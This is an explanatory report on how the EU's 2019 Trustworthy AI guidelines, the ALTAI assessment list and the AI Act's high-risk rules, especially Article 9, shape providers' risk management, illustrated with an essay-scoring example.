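# How the EU's Trustworthy AI Guidelines and the AI Act Shape AI Risk Management

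## Trustworthy AI, high-risk systems and risk management in EU law

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and entered into force on 1 August 2024. It now bans nine practices, imposes detailed duties on "high-risk" systems such as software that sorts job applications or scores exams, requires some disclosures for chatbots and synthetic media, and leaves most other AI alone. Whoever makes a high-risk system must, among other things, run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use.

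Many of these duties began as voluntary guidelines. In 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed 52 experts from universities, companies and civil society to a High-Level Expert Group on AI and asked them to write ethics guidelines to accompany its new AI strategy. The Commission wanted Europeans to trust AI enough to use it. The group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019, with seven requirements that range from human oversight to accountability. No authority checked whether companies followed them. In 2024 the EU's legislators passed the AI Act, which made most of the requirements compulsory for high-risk systems.

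The compulsory duties do not apply until 2 December 2027 for one group of systems and 2 August 2028 for another, so there is no direct evidence yet of whether they reduce harm. The available evidence is indirect and comes from the design of the process, public bodies that tried something similar early, and older laws of the same kind.

### Risk management as a loop

Engineers and safety inspectors had a routine for managing risk long before AI. Suppose a café has a steep step inside its front door. The owner first identifies the risk that customers may trip. She estimates how often and how badly, perhaps a stumble every month and a broken wrist every few years. She then evaluates that estimate against a limit she has set, such as accepting no broken bones that a few hundred euros would prevent. The risk exceeds her limit, so she reduces it. She chooses a ramp because it removes the step,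 whereas a sign would only warn people about it. Then she checks what risk remains and finds that the ramp is slippery in the rain, which is a new hazard, so she adds a rough surface. After that she monitors the risk by recording accidents in a book, and she repeats the process if there are too many.

Risk management works for a café owner partly because she sees people fall. An applicant whom a hiring program wrongly ranks at the bottom gets a polite rejection and has no reason to suspect the program, so the company that made it doesn't automatically learn of the error. It is also easier to set a limit on acceptable harm for the café. People do decide how many broken wrists to tolerate, though it is uncomfortable, but it is much less clear what rate of discrimination would be acceptable.

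Risk management in the AI Act concerns harm to other people, whereas companies often use the term to mean protecting themselves from lawsuits and losses. The draft European standard on the subject, prEN 18228, is therefore "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations", according to its catalogue entry, iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*.

### A product-safety law with rights added

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems follow the pattern of EU product-safety law, which covers products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. That law sets general requirements, and standards bodies write the technical details. The manufacturer checks the product or has it checked, attaches the CE mark and may then sell it anywhere in the EU. National authorities inspect products on the market and can order them withdrawn. The AI Act keeps this system but extends the requirements to protect fundamental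 rights as well as health and safety, so it also covers risks such as discrimination, which product-safety law did not require manufacturers to assess.

The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. This definition carries over almost unchanged from product safety law. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation of 2023 has a similar one, which the EU's railway agency reproduces in a glossary entry, ERA's *Risk*. Neither law gives a formula for combining probability and severity, but common methods include multiplying them and sorting them into a grid of low, medium and high. For burns and electric shocks, manufacturers have decades of injury data and some shared sense of which injury is worse. But the definition doesn't show how to compare a small chance of a serious injury with a large chance that a system treats older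 applicants unfairly.

EU law already had a method for deciding when someone may restrict a right, and it looks quite different. The Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union, binding since 2009, protects human dignity, privacy, non-discrimination, a fair trial and several dozen other rights and principles. It binds the EU's institutions, and the member states when they implement EU law. Most Charter rights allow limits, but a limit has to pass a proportionality test:

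- It needs a basis in law.
- It must leave the essence of the right intact.
- It must pursue a legitimate aim, meaning a general interest that the EU recognises or the protection of other people's rights.
- It must be necessary, so that no milder measure would do the job.
- Its burden must be in balance with what it achieves.

EU legislators applied this test to their own work in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Among other things, it bans AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban limits freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business. In the preamble, the legislators defended it by naming the rights it protects and stressing its narrow scope. It covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, and makers of general image tools need only "reasonable and adequate"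 safeguards. The legislators concluded that the ban preserves the essence of both freedoms. Their reasoning doesn't refer to probability. The test also rules out any measure that destroys the essence of a right, however useful the measure is, whereas a calculation of probability and severity has no such limit unless someone adds one.

### Providers and deployers

The Act assigns duties to two main roles, providers and deployers. A provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name, whether for money or for free. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except in personal, non-professional activity. A software firm that sells a CV-ranking tool is a provider, and a supermarket chain that uses it to hire staff is a deployer. A city that builds and uses its own system for checking welfare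 claims is both.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) summarise Article 25 of the Act, under which a deployer takes on a provider's obligations if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use. A supermarket chain would take on these obligations if it repurposed a general chatbot to rank job applicants.

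### Two routes to high-risk status

Under Article 6 of the EU AI Act, a system can become high-risk because of the product it belongs to or what it is used for.

Under the product route, an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, or be such a product itself, and that law must require a third party to assess the product before sale. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example. The Digital Omnibus narrowed this route in 2026. Software that serves only convenience, performance optimisation or quality control no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The Omnibus also moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, where the Act's requirements apply only through each sector's own laws. The Commission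 must therefore add matching requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

Annex III classifies AI systems as high-risk according to their use. It lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services such as welfare benefits and credit, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. In most of these areas, a faulty system is more likely to deprive someone of a job, a loan or a benefit than to injure them, so Annex III is where safety methods are hardest to apply to protecting rights.

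On both routes, much depends on the intended purpose, which is the use the provider specifies for the system, including its context and conditions. Providers therefore have some control over how their systems are classified, which the Commission tries to limit in its draft guidelines. If a provider presents a general-purpose assistant as suitable for everything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote them.

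Annex III systems also have a way out, the filter in Article 6(3). A system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The exemption applies if the system meets any one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something a person has already finished.
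- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment that Annex III covers.

*The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, gives the Commission's examples of systems that are exempt from high-risk classification: those that sort documents, rearrange information or supply the relevant rules without judging the individual case. Some exemption of this kind seems necessary, because otherwise a script that files CVs by date would carry the same duties as a program that ranks the applicants.

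The provider decides whether the filter applies, which is a problem because it saves the cost of compliance if the filter does apply. It doesn't need anyone's approval, but it must write down its assessment before the system goes on the market, register the system in an EU database, and give the assessment to a national authority on request. The Digital Omnibus kept the duty to register but reduced the information a provider must enter.

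An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the filter's four conditions. Profiling, a term from EU data protection law, means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, for example to predict their performance at work, economic situation, reliability or behaviour. A CV-ranking tool fits this description, as does a system that a welfare office uses to score claimants for likely fraud. The profiling rule probably does more than the duty to keep records to prevent the filter from exempting most Annex III systems, because a provider can more easily dispute whether a task is "narrow" or "preparatory" than whether its product evaluates people.

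### Standards and conformity assessment

The AI Act states its requirements for high-risk systems broadly, so companies will look to harmonised standards for practical detail. These are European technical standards that recognised standards bodies write at the Commission's request to support a law. Two such bodies, CEN and CENELEC, develop the standards for the Act through a joint committee, JTC 21. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the committee's members come from industry, society and academia, and the Commission's representatives attend meetings but do not draft the standards.

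Harmonised standards are voluntary, but following them gives providers a presumption of conformity. Under Article 40 of the EU AI Act, once the Official Journal of the EU publishes the reference to a standard, authorities presume that a system which follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the European Commission, this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, who must disprove conformity. A provider that does not follow the standard may still comply, but it has to demonstrate this itself. In practice, this gives the technical committee that writes a standard a large say in what the law requires.

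European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to deliver the harmonised standards by April 2025, then extended the deadline to August 2025, and that they missed both dates. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, while the others, including the one on risk management, were still in development. A published standard creates the presumption of conformity only if the Commission reviews it against the Act and decides to cite it in the Official Journal.

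Conformity assessment is the check that a system meets the Act's requirements before anyone sells or uses it. Who makes the check depends on the kind of system, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page:

- For Annex I products such as medical devices, the provider follows the procedure in the existing product law, which may involve a notified body, an independent assessor that a member state has designated.
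- For biometric systems, the provider may assess itself if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own substitute specifications. Otherwise it must bring in a notified body.
- For the other seven areas of Annex III, the provider assesses itself, and the procedure has no place for a notified body.

The AI Act does not require an outside assessment of systems for hiring, exam scoring, credit scoring or welfare decisions before they go into use. Providers assess these systems themselves, and must do so again after a substantial modification. The Commission can extend outside assessment to these areas, but must consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work. Until it does so, market surveillance authorities provide the outside scrutiny once the systems are in use.

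### Where the law stands

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2027 for Annex I systems. The Digital Omnibus moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the Annex III duties would have applied.

In the preamble, the legislators gave their reasons for postponing the duties. Standards, guidance, national supervisory authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment were all late. The legislators argued that keeping the original date would therefore have raised compliance costs by more than was justified. Businesses had made the same argument, and Duball (2026) reported in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that more than 110 EU-based companies had lobbied for a two-year pause. The argument has substance because the missed deadlines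 are documented, although the Commission was responsible for some of the delay.

The legislators also wrote that the amendments would not reduce the level of protection. That is harder to accept for the postponement. The Annex III duties start sixteen months later than planned, and a transitional rule exempts systems already on the market by then unless their design later changes significantly. A system counts as on the market once the provider has sold or supplied the first unit of that type and model. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it unchanged to private employers without ever meeting the high-risk requirements. Each month of delay increases the number of exempt systems. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

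The guidance on classification is also unfinished. The Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on which systems are high-risk, with practical examples. The Commission released a draft on 19 May and invited comments until 23 June. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (Secure Privacy, 2026), a compliance company's guide, says the deadline was extended to 23 July and that the Commission intends to adopt the final version by the end of the year. As of early December 2026, the guidelines still appear to be a draft, and no notice of adoption has surfaced. The new guidance that *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported on 24 November was a different document, a draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment that some deployers must carry out. The final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union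 can interpret the Act authoritatively.

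## The 2019 ethics guidelines and their assessment list

The High-Level Expert Group on AI started from fundamental rights and worked down to questions that a development team could answer. Its *Ethics Guidelines* defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. Stahl and Leach (2022) report in *Assessing the ethical and social concerns of artificial intelligence in neuroinformatics research* that the group concentrated on ethics and assumed that lawyers would deal with the law and engineers with robustness.

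The group derived four ethical principles from the rights. Respect for human autonomy means that AI should support people's decisions and not take them over. The second principle is prevention of harm. Fairness covers equal treatment and also a way to seek redress. Explicability means that people should be able to learn how a system works and why it produced a result. The group then translated these principles into seven requirements:

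- **Human agency and oversight:** people can make informed decisions and can intervene in what the system does.
- **Technical robustness and safety:** the system is accurate and reliable, resists attacks and has a fallback when it fails.
- **Privacy and data governance:** the organisation protects personal data and controls the quality of its data and access to it.
- **Transparency:** people can trace and explain the system's results, and they know its limits.
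- **Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness:** the organisation avoids unfair bias, makes the system accessible and involves the people it affects.
- **Societal and environmental well-being:** the organisation considers effects on the environment, work and democracy.
- **Accountability:** outsiders can audit the system, and people it harms can obtain redress.

The last step was to turn the requirements into questions that organisations answer about their own systems. The final version, the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, came out in July 2020. It has 69 main questions, many with follow-ups.

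The Charter's ban on discrimination, for example, leads to the principle of fairness, then to the requirement of non-discrimination, and then to a question about whether the team tested the system for specific groups of people. Each step is easier to act on than the one before. But although the Charter forbids discrimination, a company can answer "no" to the question without breaking any rule.

### From the draft to the final list

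The group had published a draft list with the guidelines, and the Commission piloted it from June to December 2019. More than 350 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020). The group also drew on fifty in-depth interviews with companies, two public questionnaires and an online forum for best practices.

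The expert group then revised the questions and moved the fundamental rights impact assessment, which the draft had placed under human agency, to the front of the list. A research centre in Ireland built a web version that produces scores and recommendations.

A smaller change matters more for risk management. The 2020 questions no longer use the word "unacceptable". Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, quote two draft questions that did, one about discriminatory results and one about the number of inaccurate predictions. To answer the second, a team needed some idea of how many errors were too many. The 2020 questions cover whether low accuracy could have damaging consequences and whether the team monitors accuracy, so a team can answer them without setting a limit.

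### The rights questions

The expert group advises organisations to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they turn to the seven requirements. It gives sample questions on discrimination, the rights of the child, personal data, and freedom of expression and assembly. Most of the follow-up questions concern procedure, such as whether the organisation has processes to test for and correct discrimination, so a company could truthfully answer "yes" to them while its system discriminates.

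The question on personal data comes closest to the Charter's proportionality test, because it covers whether the use of the data is necessary and proportionate to its purpose. The questions on the other three topics don't prompt a team to consider whether a milder measure would achieve the same aim.

The rights assessment is also easy to skip. Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham (2023), in *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence*, point out that private companies rarely carry out such assessments and that the web tool doesn't include one. Skipping the assessment, or finding serious problems through it, doesn't change a company's ALTAI score. They call this an urgent oversight.

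### What two of the requirements involve

Suppose a company sells software that scores school essays. For the requirement on human agency and oversight, its team would consider whether students might not realise that an algorithm scored their essays, and whether teachers might rely too much on the scores. The team would then state which forms of human oversight it uses. With a human "in the loop", a teacher can intervene in every score. With a human "on the loop", people can intervene during design and monitor the system in use. A human "in command" decides whether and when to use the system and can override it. Other questions cover training for these people, ways to detect harmful effects and a procedure for stopping the system safely.

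The team would need evidence for its answers. For medical systems, *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* suggests an interface that lets staff overrule a result, a display of how confident the system is, rules for passing doubtful cases on, and training materials. The essay company could produce similar evidence.

The team would still have to decide how much oversight is enough. The ALTAI glossary notes that intervention in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable, and that less oversight calls for more testing and stricter governance, but it doesn't specify how much of each is needed. The question about over-reliance is also open-ended. The company could justify a "yes" by adding a warning to the manual, or by giving teachers some deliberately wrong scores and counting how many they correct, but only the experiment would show whether teachers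 notice mistakes.

Under diversity, non-discrimination and fairness, the team would need a breakdown of who wrote the training essays, error rates for different groups of students, a channel for reporting bias, and tests with assistive technology such as screen readers. It would also need a definition of fairness and a way to measure it. The expert group asks whether the team considered other definitions and consulted the affected communities.

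Whether software counts as fair can depend on the definition of fairness. Suppose that 60 percent of essays by native speakers and 40 percent of essays by recent immigrants deserve a pass. Software that passes exactly those essays makes no errors, so it is fair if fairness means equal error rates but unfair if it means equal pass rates. The company could equalise pass rates only by giving some essays the wrong result. The expert group doesn't recommend a definition or suggest how large a gap between groups is tolerable. Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, call the lack of suggested definitions a major issue and want recommendations for each field.

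### ALTAI applied to real systems

The largest published application of ALTAI is Stahl and Leach's survey of the Human Brain Project, a European neuroscience programme with more than 500 staff. Ethics reviewers had asked the project to explain how its AI met the criteria for trustworthiness. Stahl and Leach adapted the ALTAI questions into an online survey and analysed 115 responses. Seventy-five respondents said they did not work with AI, and 26 said their AI was not "significant", meaning not designed to interact with people in ways that might affect them or society. That left 14 people to answer the ethical questions, while the other 101 had in effect decided for themselves that their work needed no further scrutiny.

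Many of the 14 respondents deferred the questions, answering that effects on autonomy, privacy or the environment would be "application-specific", or that their system was too far from being a product. Three thought their system might produce discriminatory outcomes. When asked what they had done about it, one replied only, "Fundamental problem of AI". Respondents gave more concrete answers about accuracy, where they could describe their tests.

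The survey was only partly a fair trial of ALTAI. The researchers answered alone, although the expert group recommends that a team from several disciplines complete the list, and Stahl and Leach did no separate rights assessment. But they expect many other research projects to take the same shortcut, which seems likely because a list of questions is easy to email.

In *ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies*, Rajamäki, Gioulekas and colleagues (2023) used the web version of the assessment list to assess three pilots of home-care technology for people over 60. One combined a smart mirror with fall sensors, another tracked patients' movements during rehabilitation exercises, and the third monitored the health of people with chronic diseases when they travelled. One leader answered the questions for each pilot. The pilots did best on transparency and worst on technical robustness and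 safety.

The participants found the tool easy to use but could not tell from their scores what to improve. The recommendations also did not seem to match the scores. Two of the three pilots received no recommendations on technical robustness, the requirement with the worst result, whereas there were 43 on fairness. *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0* describes a similar mismatch, in which the tool gave no advice on the two requirements where an industrial system scored lower. The developers have not published how each answer affects the score, so users can't find out why these mismatches occur. Rajamäki and colleagues eventually wrote their own, simpler list of recommendations.

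Borg and colleagues tried the list on SMIRK, a prototype that brakes a car automatically when it detects a pedestrian, answering on behalf of a fictional supplier. They considered most of the list applicable but set aside every question on societal and environmental well-being as too broad for a supplier of one component. They also set aside the question about redress because the driver remains responsible for the car. This exclusion is debatable, because the question concerns any application that can harm individuals, and a braking system can harm pedestrians and people in the car behind.

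Unlike the other systems, SMIRK had an industry standard to draw on for ALTAI's question about defining risk levels. ISO 26262, a car safety standard, rates a hazard by its severity, how often people are exposed to it and whether the driver can control it. A separate hazard workshop had already identified the main danger, which was that the car would brake for a pedestrian who wasn't there and cause a rear-end collision. ALTAI worked fairly well for SMIRK partly because the car industry had already done the risk analysis. A company that scores essays has no comparable standard for deciding how serious an unfair grade is.

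### Why the list is not a risk management process

ALTAI helps teams with the café owner's first step, identifying what could go wrong, and prompts them to keep monitoring. It helps much less with the steps in between, which are estimating, evaluating and reducing risks.

The assessment list, ALTAI, has no scale of severity or probability. The expert group asks whether the team has defined "risks, risk metrics and risk levels", but supplies none. The web tool's scale, from "non-existing" to "fully adequate", records how well the team thinks it meets each requirement. Stahl and Leach found that a research team can imagine endless consequences of its work, and that ALTAI gives little guidance on how likely one must be before the team should act on it.

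ALTAI also has no threshold for acceptable risk and no order of priority. Radclyffe and colleagues observe that the same questions apply to software that allocates seats on a plane and software that flies it.

Finally, ALTAI doesn't require developers to act on a bad answer. Under the guidelines, if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, development and use of the system should not proceed in that form. ALTAI turned this rule into a question about whether the team documents and explains its trade-offs. *Trustworthy Data-driven Chronological Age Estimation from Panoramic Dental Images* (2026) shows how little a low score can lead to. Its system estimates people's ages from dental X-rays, and its weakest requirement was human agency and oversight. The developers responded by adding a disclaimer to the software that affirmed their respect for human autonomy.

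The expert group could fairly reply that it never set out to design a risk management process. It intended ALTAI for "flexible use", so that organisations could pick the relevant questions and add their own. Its aim was to encourage reflection and raise awareness. It expressly gave no guarantee that a system assessed with the list would meet the seven requirements. It would also have been hard to write a severity scale that suited both car brakes and school essays. Despite their criticisms, Radclyffe and colleagues think ALTAI was a big step forward because it moved the discussion from principles to what organisations do.

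This is a good defence of the list as a teaching aid, but it is weaker once funders start to rely on the list. The EU's research programme, Horizon Europe, "strongly encouraged" applicants to use ALTAI to detect and address risks. The Human Brain Project's experience also suggests that sending people questions doesn't necessarily make them reflect.

### Which requirements became law

The AI Act refers to the guidelines in its preamble, and *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) describes them as the backbone of the Act's approach to trustworthiness. The Act's articles are not named after the seven requirements, but most of the requirements match articles by subject.

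| Requirement | Main articles of the AI Act | Status for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | 14 (human oversight), 26 (deployers' duties) | Binding on oversight; ALTAI's questions about emotional attachment and addiction have no direct counterpart |
| Technical robustness and safety | 9 (risk management), 15 (accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity) | Binding |
| Privacy and data governance | 10 (data and data governance) | Binding; privacy itself remains mainly a matter for data protection law |
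| Transparency | 11 (technical documentation), 12 (logs), 13 (information for deployers), 50 (chatbots and synthetic media), 86 (explanation of individual decisions) | Binding |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 10 (checks for bias in data), 16 (accessibility), 27 (rights assessment by certain deployers) | Partly binding; diverse teams and stakeholder participation are voluntary under Article 95 |
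| Societal and environmental well-being | 95 (voluntary codes of conduct) | Largely voluntary |
| Accountability | 17 (quality management), 43 (conformity assessment), 72 (monitoring after sale), 73 (reporting serious incidents) | Binding |

Societal and environmental well-being is the requirement that legislators mostly left out of the compulsory duties. Article 95 encourages voluntary codes of conduct, which can cover energy efficiency and the guidelines themselves, and Recital 165 encourages providers of high-risk systems to adopt these voluntary requirements too. A few related duties are binding. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace, whereas ALTAI also includes consulting them. Providers must report incidents that seriously harm the environment, and makers of general-purpose models generally have to document their energy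 consumption. But the provider of a high-risk system has no general duty to reduce its energy use or assess its effect on democracy.

The AI Act also changed the guidelines' approach to fairness. It requires providers to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination and to take appropriate measures against them. It doesn't require them to choose a definition of fairness or discuss one with the people affected, although ALTAI suggests doing both.

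### Trustworthiness and acceptable risk

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt argue that the Act mistakenly treats an AI system as trustworthy if its risks are acceptable. They analysed the Commission's 2021 proposal and limited their argument to AI in public institutions. The proposal banned practices with "unacceptable" risks, required the remaining risks of high-risk systems to be "acceptable", and presented conformity assessment as a way to ensure trustworthiness.

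Laux and colleagues object that providers would mostly judge for themselves which risks were acceptable, although they have a financial interest in selling the system and citizens may see its risks quite differently. Another objection is that nobody can settle whether a system is trustworthy before it goes on the market, because, in their view, an institution earns trust by repeatedly explaining itself and answering for its mistakes. They also warn that people's trust in a system may not match its trustworthiness. For example, assuring people that a human is involved may increase their trust even if that human has almost no influence on the decision.

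The articles in the table count against the broadest form of this argument. A provider can't omit logs, technical documentation or human oversight merely because it considers the risk acceptable, since these are separate duties. The Act also requires monitoring and incident reports after sale, so it doesn't treat trustworthiness as something a provider establishes once. The 2019 guidelines had also linked trustworthiness with acceptability before the Act did, as Laux and colleagues acknowledge.

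Even so, the separate duties depend partly on how the provider assesses risk. Article 8 requires providers to take their risk management into account when they meet the other requirements, and Article 14 ties the amount of oversight partly to the risks. A provider that underestimates the harm of a wrong essay score could therefore design too little oversight.

The objection about who decides what risk is acceptable holds up best, because the final Act still leaves that judgement to the provider. The parts of the guidelines that would have given affected people a say, such as stakeholder participation in design, are now among the voluntary measures in Article 95.

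*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* gives a more sympathetic interpretation, in which risk is the basis for assigning signs of trustworthiness such as the CE mark. With regulators supervising, people can then rely on the mark without having to understand each system. This makes sense for a lift or a toaster, which most people are happy to use without knowing how it works. But the mark is only as reliable as the check behind it, and providers of essay-scoring software carry out that check themselves.

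## Article 9 of the AI Act: the risk management system providers must run

Article 9 requires most of the steps that ALTAI left out. The provider of a high-risk system must estimate the system's risks, reduce them and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and must keep doing this while the system is in use. A provider that fails to do so faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller firms, the limit is the lower of the two.

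Articles 10 to 15 require specific safeguards, such as suitable data and human oversight. In *Risk Management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, Schuett (2023) describes Article 9 as a backup for these safeguards. Some risks will remain even if a provider meets all the other requirements, and Article 9 requires the provider to find them and take further measures. Schuett analysed the Commission's 2021 proposal, but much of his interpretation still fits the final law. The current text of Article 9 has ten paragraphs (reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

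### Setting up the process

Under paragraph 1, a provider must establish, implement, document and maintain a risk management system. The Act doesn't define these verbs, so Schuett suggests meanings for them. Under these meanings, the company that sells essay-scoring software to schools establishes the system when its managers approve written procedures, and implements it when its developers understand and follow them. The company documents the system by describing it in an orderly form that can be shown to an authority, and maintains it through regular reviews and updates. The result is a set of written procedures, which the company also describes in its technical documentation.

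Paragraph 2 requires a "continuous iterative process" that the provider plans and runs throughout the system's life, with regular review, but it doesn't specify how often. Schuett considers two rounds the bare minimum, one during development and one before release. The essay company would need more, because the process continues for as long as schools use the software. The Act doesn't prescribe how to record each round, but a dated version of the risk assessment would be the obvious evidence that it took place.

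### Finding and estimating risks

Paragraph 2 divides the process into four steps. In the first, the provider identifies and analyses the known and reasonably foreseeable risks that the system can pose to health, safety or fundamental rights when used for its intended purpose. The 2021 proposal did not name these three interests in the article. The final Act does, so a provider cannot look only for risks to physical safety.

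Schuett argues that "known" should cover whatever a provider could learn with reasonable effort. Otherwise, a company could avoid the duty by not looking. If a public AI incident database includes a case of scoring software marking down non-native speakers, the essay company should treat that risk as known. For risks that have not yet caused harm, he proposes as a rule of thumb that providers must put more effort into foreseeing more serious potential harms. The provider would record this step as a list of hazards and the people each could affect.

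Next, the provider estimates how likely and how severe the harm is and evaluates whether the risk is acceptable. This step also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, which need not be malicious. For example, a teacher might use scores meant for practice essays to decide who repeats a year. The definition of such misuse also includes interaction with other AI systems, so the company should consider students who use a chatbot to write whatever earns a high score. The company would record its estimate of each risk and the reasons for it.

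In the third step, the provider evaluates other risks it finds through post-market monitoring, which means collecting data about the system in use. Schuett points out that this step covers uses the provider could not have foreseen, once it has data showing that they happen.

Finally, point (d) requires the provider to adopt "appropriate and targeted" measures. This duty probably covers the risks of misuse as well as those of intended use. Read literally, point (d) excludes misuse because it refers only to risks identified under point (a), which covers only intended use. But paragraph 5 requires providers to reduce the risks they identified and evaluated under paragraph 2 as a whole, and there would be little point in making them estimate the risks of misuse if they did not have to reduce them.

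Paragraph 3 limits the whole article to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through design, development or adequate technical information. This wording came from the Council, which represents the member states' governments. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes it as a boundary around the risks that providers can mitigate technically. The boundary matters for AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, because their behaviour depends heavily on the tools and permissions that deployers give them. Deployers have fewer duties under the Act, so nobody may be clearly responsible for some of these risks.

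Read literally, paragraph 3 would also exclude a serious risk that nobody can reduce, so the provider would never have to judge whether it was acceptable. Few risks to individuals should be excluded this way, because providers can usually warn deployers or narrow the intended purpose. Broader effects on society are more likely to be excluded. For example, if schools start teaching students to write for the software, the company could argue that no reasonable design change would prevent it. The Act doesn't expressly require a record of excluded risks, but without one an authority could not tell whether the company had considered them.

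### Reducing risks

Paragraph 4 requires providers to consider how the Act's requirements affect each other. For example, the essay company may need data on students' ethnic origin to check its software for bias, but collecting that data puts the students' privacy at risk. The Act allows providers to use such data only when strictly necessary and under conditions that include restricted access and later deletion. The company would record why other data, such as synthetic data, would not have been enough.

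Paragraph 5 sets an order for risk reduction measures:

1. The provider eliminates or reduces risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible.
2. Where appropriate, it adds controls for risks that it cannot eliminate.
3. It gives deployers the information that Article 13 requires and, where appropriate, training.

Schuett traces this order to ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises people who write safety standards to put safe design first, then guards, then information for users. Suppose the essay software gives recent immigrants lower scores than their essays deserve. The company could retrain the software on more varied essays, then route uncertain scores to a teacher, and finally tell schools about any weakness that remains. A warning alone would be a poor choice if retraining were feasible, because it would work only if busy teachers remembered it. The company must also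 consider what knowledge and training it can expect schools to have, so it shouldn't rely on teachers to interpret a table of error rates.

The remaining risk from each hazard must then be acceptable, and so must the overall remaining risk. The overall risk matters because small risks can add up for the same person, such as a student who is a recent immigrant and has dyslexia. If the provider cannot reduce the risk to an acceptable level, Schuett concludes that development and deployment must stop, which Article 9 implies but doesn't state. The Act's preamble adds that providers should document and explain their choice of measures.

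### Testing and vulnerable groups

Paragraphs 6 to 8 cover testing. A provider tests its system to choose suitable risk management measures, to check that it performs consistently for its intended purpose, and to check that it meets the Act's other requirements. Schuett notes that the last check makes sense only for technical requirements such as accuracy, since there is no obvious metric for record-keeping. The provider can test at any point in development, but must do so before the system goes on the market. It may also test in real-world conditions under the separate rules of Article 60. Schuett sees no problem with hiring another company to run the tests, as long as the provider remains responsible.

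The tests must use metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider has defined in advance. The essay company might decide, before it sees any results, that the software must agree with experienced teachers on at least 95 percent of pass decisions, and that this rate may differ by no more than two percentage points between groups of students. If the software misses the target by a point, the company cannot quietly lower it. The 2021 proposal referred to "preliminarily defined" metrics, which Schuett took as a sign that providers might have to revise them. The final wording, "prior defined", more clearly requires providers to define the metrics first. But the Act only requires thresholds to be appropriate to the intended purpose, so a company could still choose easy ones. The record consists of the thresholds, the date the company set them and the test results.

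Under paragraph 9, the provider must consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 and, as appropriate, other vulnerable groups. The 2021 proposal mentioned only children. Most of the people affected by essay-scoring software may be minors, so its provider would have to consider them throughout the assessment. But the paragraph requires only "consideration" and does not set a stricter limit on risks to children.

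### Links to the provider's other duties

Risk management influences how a provider meets its other duties under the Act, and information returns from those duties to the risk assessment.

| Article | What risk management contributes | What the provider learns for its next assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 10: data | Which groups and settings the data must represent | Gaps and biases in the data |
| 11: technical documentation | A description of the process, its measures and its tests | Whether the evidence for each decision is complete |
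| 12: logging | Which events could signal a risk | When and how the system fails in use |
| 13: information for deployers | Known limits and foreseeable risks | Which instructions deployers misunderstand |
| 14: human oversight | How much oversight the risks call for | How often people correct the system |
| 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Which errors and attacks matter most | Test results |
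| 17: quality management | A required part of the quality management system | Problems that internal checks reveal |
| 72: post-market monitoring | Which remaining risks to watch | New risks and better estimates of old ones |
| 73: serious incidents | A basis for recognising and investigating incidents | Causes of harm and the corrections needed |

The quality management system in Article 17 is the provider's set of written policies and responsibilities for complying with the Act, and risk management is one part of it. The provider could use this system to decide who approves a remaining risk and who must act if monitoring reveals a problem.

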